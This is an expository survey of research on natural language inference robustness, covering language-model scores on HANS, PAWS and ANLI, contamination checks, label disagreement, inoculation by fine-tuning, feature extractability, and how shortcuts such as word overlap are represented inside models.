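*Lost in Inference* tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on several NLI datasets. Almost all did poorly without examples in the prompt, improved greatly with one, and gained little from more than about ten. On the third round of ANLI, none scored above 70%, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That is still far above the 44.4% that RoBERTa reached after training on all three rounds. The models were only pre-trained and chose an answer letter without writing any reasoning, so the chat models built from them could score higher.

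*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model released in 2024, scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. In the original HANS study, crowdworkers scored 76% and linguists scored 97%.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o an *Abstract Meaning Representation* of each sentence, a graph that shows who did what to whom and leaves out much of the grammar. Such a graph seems well suited to HANS, because the sentences in its difficult pairs differ in who did what to whom.

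| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 91 | 82 |
| Sentences and graphs | 75 | 87 |
| Graphs only | 68 | 70 |

The graphs made GPT-4o more likely to answer "non-entailment." They exaggerate small differences in wording and structure, which helps on HANS, where such differences often matter. In MNLI, two sentences can have the same meaning but quite different graphs, so GPT-4o rejected many hypotheses that did follow from the premise. The researchers conclude that the gain on HANS did not come from a better grasp of meaning.

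Adding graphs during fine-tuning didn't help BERT either. BERT trained on sentences alone answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs and scored 52%. With graphs added to the sentences, it answered "non-entailment" for about 87% and scored 47% or 49%, depending on the graph encoding.

Scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 on HANS, PAWS and ANLI are hard to find, partly because developers rarely report NLI results. *Lost in Inference* found that, among the papers introducing large language models, only the GPT-3 paper reported them. The older models' failures are poor evidence about current models, which differ in size and training.

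Tests of related abilities give some idea of the progress since then. On 70 questions from *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deduction, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 72.9% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 87.1%. That difference isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of models compared. On the longest proofs, o1 scored 40% and GPT-5.5 scored 84%.

Recent NLI tests often target other weaknesses. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on inferences that depend on knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. For example, buying a "Golden Pillow" at a Thai fruit stall contradicts buying bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The researchers removed pairs that a word-counting classifier or a fine-tuned DeBERTa model could answer, and rewrote some of them to make a harder set, on which average scores were 11.6% lower in the regional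 languages and 13.2% lower in English. They attribute most errors to missing cultural knowledge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little.

### Whether models have seen the tests

HANS, PAWS and ANLI have been on the internet for years, so their examples and answers may be in the text that newer models train on. Such *contamination* could raise a score without making the model more robust.

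*Lost in Inference* checked for this by pre-training two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on text the researchers could search. They looked for strings of eight *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both a test item and the training text. They then calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on items without such overlap.

The gain was close to zero for SNLI, MNLI and HANS, and the search found almost no HANS items in the training text. For ANLI, nearly every item contained a string that also appeared in the training text, probably because the passages come from public sources. This left too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

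These results apply to two models and one collection of text, so they can't rule out contamination in commercial models such as GPT-4o, whose training data outsiders can't search. HANS would be especially vulnerable, because training on part of the set would probably also teach a model the templates used to generate the rest.

### When people disagree about the answer

For some sentence pairs, no single label is clearly right. *ChaosNLI* (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of more than 4,500 items from three datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. In one pair, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba" but "they" wouldn't like it, and the hypothesis is that annexation is a great idea. Sixty-nine people chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. Llama 3.1 also chose neutral, which counts as an error.

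*Lost in Inference* replaced each item's original label with the most common of its 100 new ones. This changed 32% of the MNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels. Accuracy on the MNLI items rose from 57.7% to 67.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 64.0% to 69.7% for the largest Llama. The ChaosNLI items are harder than average, so the share of doubtful labels in the full datasets is probably lower. Still, the researchers examined 40 of the largest Llama's errors on MNLI and found at least some ambiguity in all of them.

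A fairer measure might compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. The researchers used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a model's distribution *P* and the human distribution *Q*, with *M* as their average,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the labels. In the Cuba example, a model that gave contradiction a probability of 100% would agree with the majority but have a divergence of about 0.18 from the human answers. Larger models were closer to people on this measure, but the distance was still much greater than between two groups of people.

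Disagreement among raters matters less for the challenge sets. PAWS leaves out the pairs they disagreed on most, and HANS doesn't require models to separate neutral from contradiction. Wrong labels are too rare in ANLI to explain much of the gap between 70% and a perfect score.

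## What do the gains show about what models learn?

A higher challenge-set score may mean that a model has learned to use grammar, or only that it has found another way to get those answers right. One way to investigate is to see how easily further training fixes the model's failures. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) further trained models from an ordinary dataset on at most 1,000 challenge examples, then tested them again on both kinds of data.

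### Three outcomes of a small dose

If the model now does well on both tests, its original training data probably lacked examples of that kind. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels are distributed differently or one contains clues that the other lacks.

The NLI experiments used two models from before BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MNLI.

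| Challenge set | What is unusual about it | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, MNLI score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, MNLI score kept |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word, such as "ordets" | Little change on either test |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change on either test |
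| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Gap closed, MNLI score fell |

On the first two sets, training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that models fail these tests mostly because the training data lacks similar examples. However, the models may simply have learned to ignore one fixed phrase, which would improve their scores on the word-overlap test without making them rely less on overlap elsewhere.

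Failure on spelling errors looks more like a weakness of the model. A version of ESIM that also read individual letters did no better, so unfamiliar words don't fully explain the problem. The length test is less informative because ESIM's initial score on it was only 2.5 points below its MNLI score.

The numerical test shows how misleading a recovery can be. ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples, which are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. Three rules that never look at a number can label most of the test correctly:

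| Where "more than" or "less than" appears | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 of 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,532 of 2,664 |
| Only in the premise | Entailment | 2,466 of 3,697 |

Together, these rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%, while guessing would get a third right. The models probably learned similar rules, which would also explain why they got worse at MNLI.

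The method can't diagnose anything when one label dominates the challenge set. In a related test built from antonyms, every example is labeled "contradiction," so a model can get a perfect score by learning to always predict that label.

BERT's later results on HANS and PAWS mostly match the first outcome. Adding pairs from either set to the training data greatly raised the challenge score and barely changed the ordinary score. This suggests that the original training data caused the earlier low scores, but it doesn't show what BERT learned from the new pairs.

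### Which feature a model uses

Researchers had found apparently conflicting evidence about BERT's knowledge of grammar. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from a model's internal representation of it. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. But BERT's answers on HANS suggested that it wasn't using this information.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses: how easily the model can extract each feature after pre-training, and how often the fine-tuning data separates the features. They call the feature that determines the right answer the *target* feature and the one behind the shortcut the *spurious* feature.

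They measure the evidence against the shortcut as the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the target one. For complete word overlap in MNLI, this share is between 0.06% and 0.19%, based on published counts of counterexamples.

They measure extractability by *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to send someone labels marking whether each sentence has a certain feature. The receiver already has the sentences. The first few labels take one bit each. The sender and receiver then train the same classifier on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, repeating this with larger and larger blocks. A label that the classifier gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits in total.

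Suppose there are 1,000 labels and, for simplicity, the classifier is trained only once, on the first 100. If the feature is word overlap, it might then give the correct label a probability of 99% on each of the other 900:

100 + 900 × (−log₂ 0.99) ≈ 113 bits.

If the feature is who did what to whom, the same 100 examples might get the classifier only to 60%:

100 + 900 × (−log₂ 0.6) ≈ 763 bits.

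The relative extractability of the target feature is the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's, here 113/763, or about 0.15. With enough examples, the classifier might reach 99% accuracy on both features, and BERT would then appear to represent both equally well under an ordinary probe. Description length also measures how much training the classifier needed to reach that accuracy.

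To test the idea, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 small datasets for judging whether English sentences are grammatical. In one, the target feature is subject-verb agreement. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, and the version with "wounds" is not. The spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb, which every grammatical training sentence had. The researchers varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which each model was nearly perfect.

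The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract, models used it even if no training example separated it from the spurious feature.

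This refines the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that BERT has grammatical knowledge it doesn't use. A model can have this knowledge to varying degrees, and how much evidence it needs before using it varies with the degree. The experiments don't show that extractability causes this difference, though. To test that, Lovering and colleagues suggest making a feature easier to extract through intermediate training, then checking whether models use it more. They also studied only one shortcut at a time, whereas real data has many.

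In NLI, too, models relied less on a shortcut when fewer training examples fit it. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) added an artificial shortcut to MNLI and varied the share of training examples that fit it. As the share fell from 90% to 60%, accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut rose from 61.7% to 78.5%, and accuracy on examples that fit it fell from 97.1% to 90.9%. Accuracy on the original test barely changed, from 83.6% to 84.1%.

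The same pattern appears when the training signal is a reward instead of a correct label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had the target feature and negative text when it didn't. On three tasks with progressively harder target features, the model needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of prompts before it stopped following the shortcut. On most tasks it still did poorly when the target feature appeared without the spurious one, a combination it had never seen in training. So it had learned when the shortcut was wrong without fully learning the intended rule.

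### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how much pre-training a model needs before it relies more on grammar than on surface clues. They pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the smaller published RoBERTa, whose pre-training data they estimate at about 30 billion words.

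Each of their 20 tasks pairs a grammatical feature with a surface one. In one task, every positive training sentence has both a main verb ending in "-ing" and "the" before "a," so either rule fits the training data. On the test sentences, the two rules give opposite labels. The researchers scored each model from −1, for always following the surface rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one. A model that follows the grammatical rule on 75% of the sentences with each label scores 0.5.

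They first checked whether each model could learn each feature on its own. Models could learn most features even with little pre-training, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the four grammatical features poorly.

Being able to learn a grammatical feature didn't make a model prefer it. When the training data left the choice open, only the published RoBERTa tended to follow grammar, and even it often followed the surface rule. The others needed counterexamples:

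| Words of pre-training | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not use sentence length even without counterexamples, but they were much more likely to adopt a rule based on capital letters than any grammatical one.

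Warstadt and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of extra pre-training comes from learning which features matter. The models trained on less data were also smaller, and the published RoBERTa had a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The features are also much simpler than entailment, which combines grammar with word meanings and knowledge of the world. A preference for grammar in these tasks may not carry over to MNLI, where the same RoBERTa still makes many overlap errors.

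Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, offers a partial explanation of how pre-training could produce such a preference. Suppose a single word *X*₁ is a spurious clue to the label *Y*, while the rest of the sentence, *X*₂, determines the label completely. A model trained to fill in blanks learns to estimate Π = P(*X*₁ | *X*₂), the probability of each word given its context. Chiang proves that if this estimate is perfect, then

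I(Π; *Y*) ≥ I(*X*₁; *Y*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The estimate is thus at least as informative about the label as the word itself, and Chiang also proves that it is about as easy to learn from. A model that uses it is relying on the context.

In a toy version of the problem with a strong spurious clue, this kind of pre-training cut the steps a two-layer network needed to reach perfect accuracy from 1,953 to 857. The theory suits clues such as "nobody" in a hypothesis, but it doesn't directly cover word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences and has no single word to blank out.

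### Word overlap inside the models

Much larger and newer models still give similar representations to sentences that share many words. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) took sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. At every layer of a model, they checked whether the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

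Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth. Performance often dipped around the middle layers and recovered later. Versions trained to follow instructions performed like the original models up to about the middle and better after that, but they still made many errors. Two models trained to measure similarity of meaning were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did something to whom, the kind of change that HANS and PAWS test.

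These errors affect practical tools. BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing such representations, scored a distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases.

Rizwan and colleagues reduced each sentence to one list of numbers, by averaging over its words or using only the last word. The model can still use details that this step discards, so the distances between these lists don't show how it would answer a question about the sentences. The results show that overlap strongly shapes the representations, but not that it determines the answers.

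Removing parts of a model gives more direct evidence. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed some of BERT's *attention heads*, the components that let one word's representation draw on other words. After fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, they searched for smaller subnetworks that gave nearly the same answers. Twelve subnetworks with half the components removed all stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one HANS construction ranged from 4% to 50%. This single trained model therefore contained several strategies, which can also differ between fine-tuning runs.

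Bhaskar and colleagues found that the same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed HANS completely. This suggests that the model does not contain a shortcut and a separate grammatical method. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both sentences. Removing these heads hurt performance on HANS, whereas it should have helped if they only carried out the shortcut.

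| Heads removed (accuracy, %) | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | Prepositional phrases | Clauses after verbs such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.4 |
| One head in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 12.7 |
| That head and two others | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 4.7 |

BERT's better answers evidently build on the same heads. This makes sense, because a model has to match each noun with its copy in the other sentence before it can notice that the doctor and the lawyer have changed places. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that as the model's HANS accuracy rose during training, it took more heads to match that accuracy, so the improvement came from adding something to the early heads. They saw the same general pattern in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that much larger models may work differently.

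The HANS columns cover only non-entailments, so part of the drop could come from the damaged model answering "entailment" more often in general.

Some shortcuts are easier to remove. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created one by inserting one actor's name only into positive movie reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but GPT-2's accuracy fell by 33 points on average when test reviews contained the name associated with the opposite label.

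The researchers then replaced the internal signals produced by an actor's name with those produced by a random name, one component at a time. The effect came mainly through a few attention heads in the last layers, which detected the name and shifted the prediction toward a label. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the prediction was in effect made before the model had processed the whole review. Switching off the heads with the largest effect cut the average loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point.

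The contrast with BERT's overlap heads probably comes from a difference between the shortcuts. A model loses little by ignoring an actor's name, which doesn't indicate whether a review is positive, but it needs to know which words two sentences share in order to compare them. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that they studied only one kind of shortcut, so other kinds may work differently.

### What a higher score can mean

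If a model's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS goes up, the model may now be using syntax, may have become less likely to answer "entailment" whatever the example, or may have learned a new shortcut. Comparing its accuracy on the two labels helps detect the second possibility.

Averaging the two accuracies isn't quite enough, because moving the cutoff for answering "entailment" can raise the average even if the model ranks the pairs no better than before. Psychologists separate a moved cutoff from a better ranking with a measure called *d′*:

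*d′* = *z*(share of right hypotheses accepted) − *z*(share of wrong hypotheses accepted),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If the model's scores for each label follow bell curves of equal width, moving the cutoff leaves *d′* unchanged. The table applies it to results for the lexical overlap part of HANS from Bandel and colleagues (the first four rows) and Min and colleagues (the last three).

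| | Right hypotheses accepted (%) | Wrong hypotheses accepted (%) | Average accuracy (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, 1 epoch | 97.3 | 96.4 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Smaller BERT, 6 epochs | 62.0 | 56.5 | 53 | 0.14 |
| Smaller RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 99.4 | 90.3 | 55 | 1.21 |
| Smaller RoBERTa, 6 epochs | 98.0 | 23.2 | 87 | 2.79 |
| BERT, MNLI only | 96 | 72 | 62 | 1.17 |
| BERT, plus 1,215 inversions | 77 | 27 | 75 | 1.35 |
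| BERT, plus 405 inversions and passives | 92 | 36 | 78 | 1.76 |

Longer training left BERT's *d′* where it was, so its gain on the wrong hypotheses was pure reluctance. RoBERTa's *d′* more than doubled.

The inversion result is less impressive than its 13-point gain in average accuracy suggests. The share of wrong hypotheses accepted fell from 72% to 27%, but the share of right ones accepted also fell, from 96% to 77%. Moving the cutoff alone to get the same drop in wrong acceptances would have lowered right acceptances to about 71%, only six points less. Mixing in passive sentences did more to improve how well the model ranked right hypotheses above wrong ones. However, these figures pool constructions that changed in different ways, and BERT's perfect score on subject-object swaps after training on the inversions suggests a larger gain there than the pooled *d′* implies.

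A model can still reach a high *d′* by using a new shortcut, because any rule that fits the test will separate its labels. To test whether a model relies on a particular shortcut, researchers need examples on which that shortcut fails, such as the passives that BERT got wrong after training on the other HANS templates.

A low score can therefore prove more than a high one. If careful readers find the test sentences clear, but a model gets nearly all of one label right and nearly all of the other wrong, it isn't reliably using the grammar that separates the two labels. A high score rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed on that test.

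### The skeptical and the favorable reading

The strongest skeptical evidence concerns methods that reduce the influence of training examples that fit the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a probe could tell from BERT's final representation whether a pair had complete word overlap. They report *compression*, the number of bits needed to encode the labels at one bit each, divided by the labels' description length. Higher values mean overlap is easier to extract.

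| BERT's training | Lexical overlap non-entailments correct (%) | Compression for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 38.9 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning with reweighted examples | 75.3 | 4.8 |

Information about word overlap was easier to extract from the model that did better on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same pattern across several methods and for the subsequence heuristic. One skeptical interpretation is that these models still depend on overlap but now use it as a reason to doubt entailment.

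*Looking at the Overlooked* adds to the doubt that these methods work by making models learn from the rare counterexamples in MNLI. It removed the training examples most like HANS and found that they did not account for the methods' gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to rely less on word overlap, although the models could also be learning from less obvious examples.

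The probe results are weaker evidence than they look, because a representation can contain information that the model doesn't use to answer. Bhaskar and colleagues' results also give a reason for overlap to remain easy to extract even if BERT doesn't use it as a shortcut, since BERT needs to match repeated words to compare their roles. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that ordinary probing can give paradoxical results and proposes instead measuring how strongly a representation favors learning a given task.

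The best evidence of real learning comes from a test of negation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built 2,678 sentence pairs for *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* by replacing a noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants." Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers."

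BERT trained on SNLI correctly classified 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but 2.2% of those with it. Geiger and colleagues then trained it on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others whose swapped nouns were not in the negated pairs used for training.

| Accuracy (%) | Negated pairs, before | Negated pairs, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
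| ESIM | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

BERT must have learned something more general than a list of word pairs. But a model that ignores word order did even better on the negated pairs. They all contain "not," so a model could do well by always reversing its usual answer. BERT stands out because it kept its SNLI accuracy. Geiger and colleagues themselves call this kind of evidence weak, because no test score guarantees anything about how a model works inside.

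They therefore compared BERT with a short algorithm that finds the relation between the two nouns, checks for "not," and reverses the relation if "not" is present. Probes suggested that BERT stored the relation between the nouns, but couldn't show that BERT used it. So the researchers changed BERT's internal states and observed how its answers changed. On large subsets of the data, the changes matched what the algorithm predicts. This is much stronger evidence of a learned rule than a score alone, but it covers only one fine-tuned model and one very regular pattern of inference.
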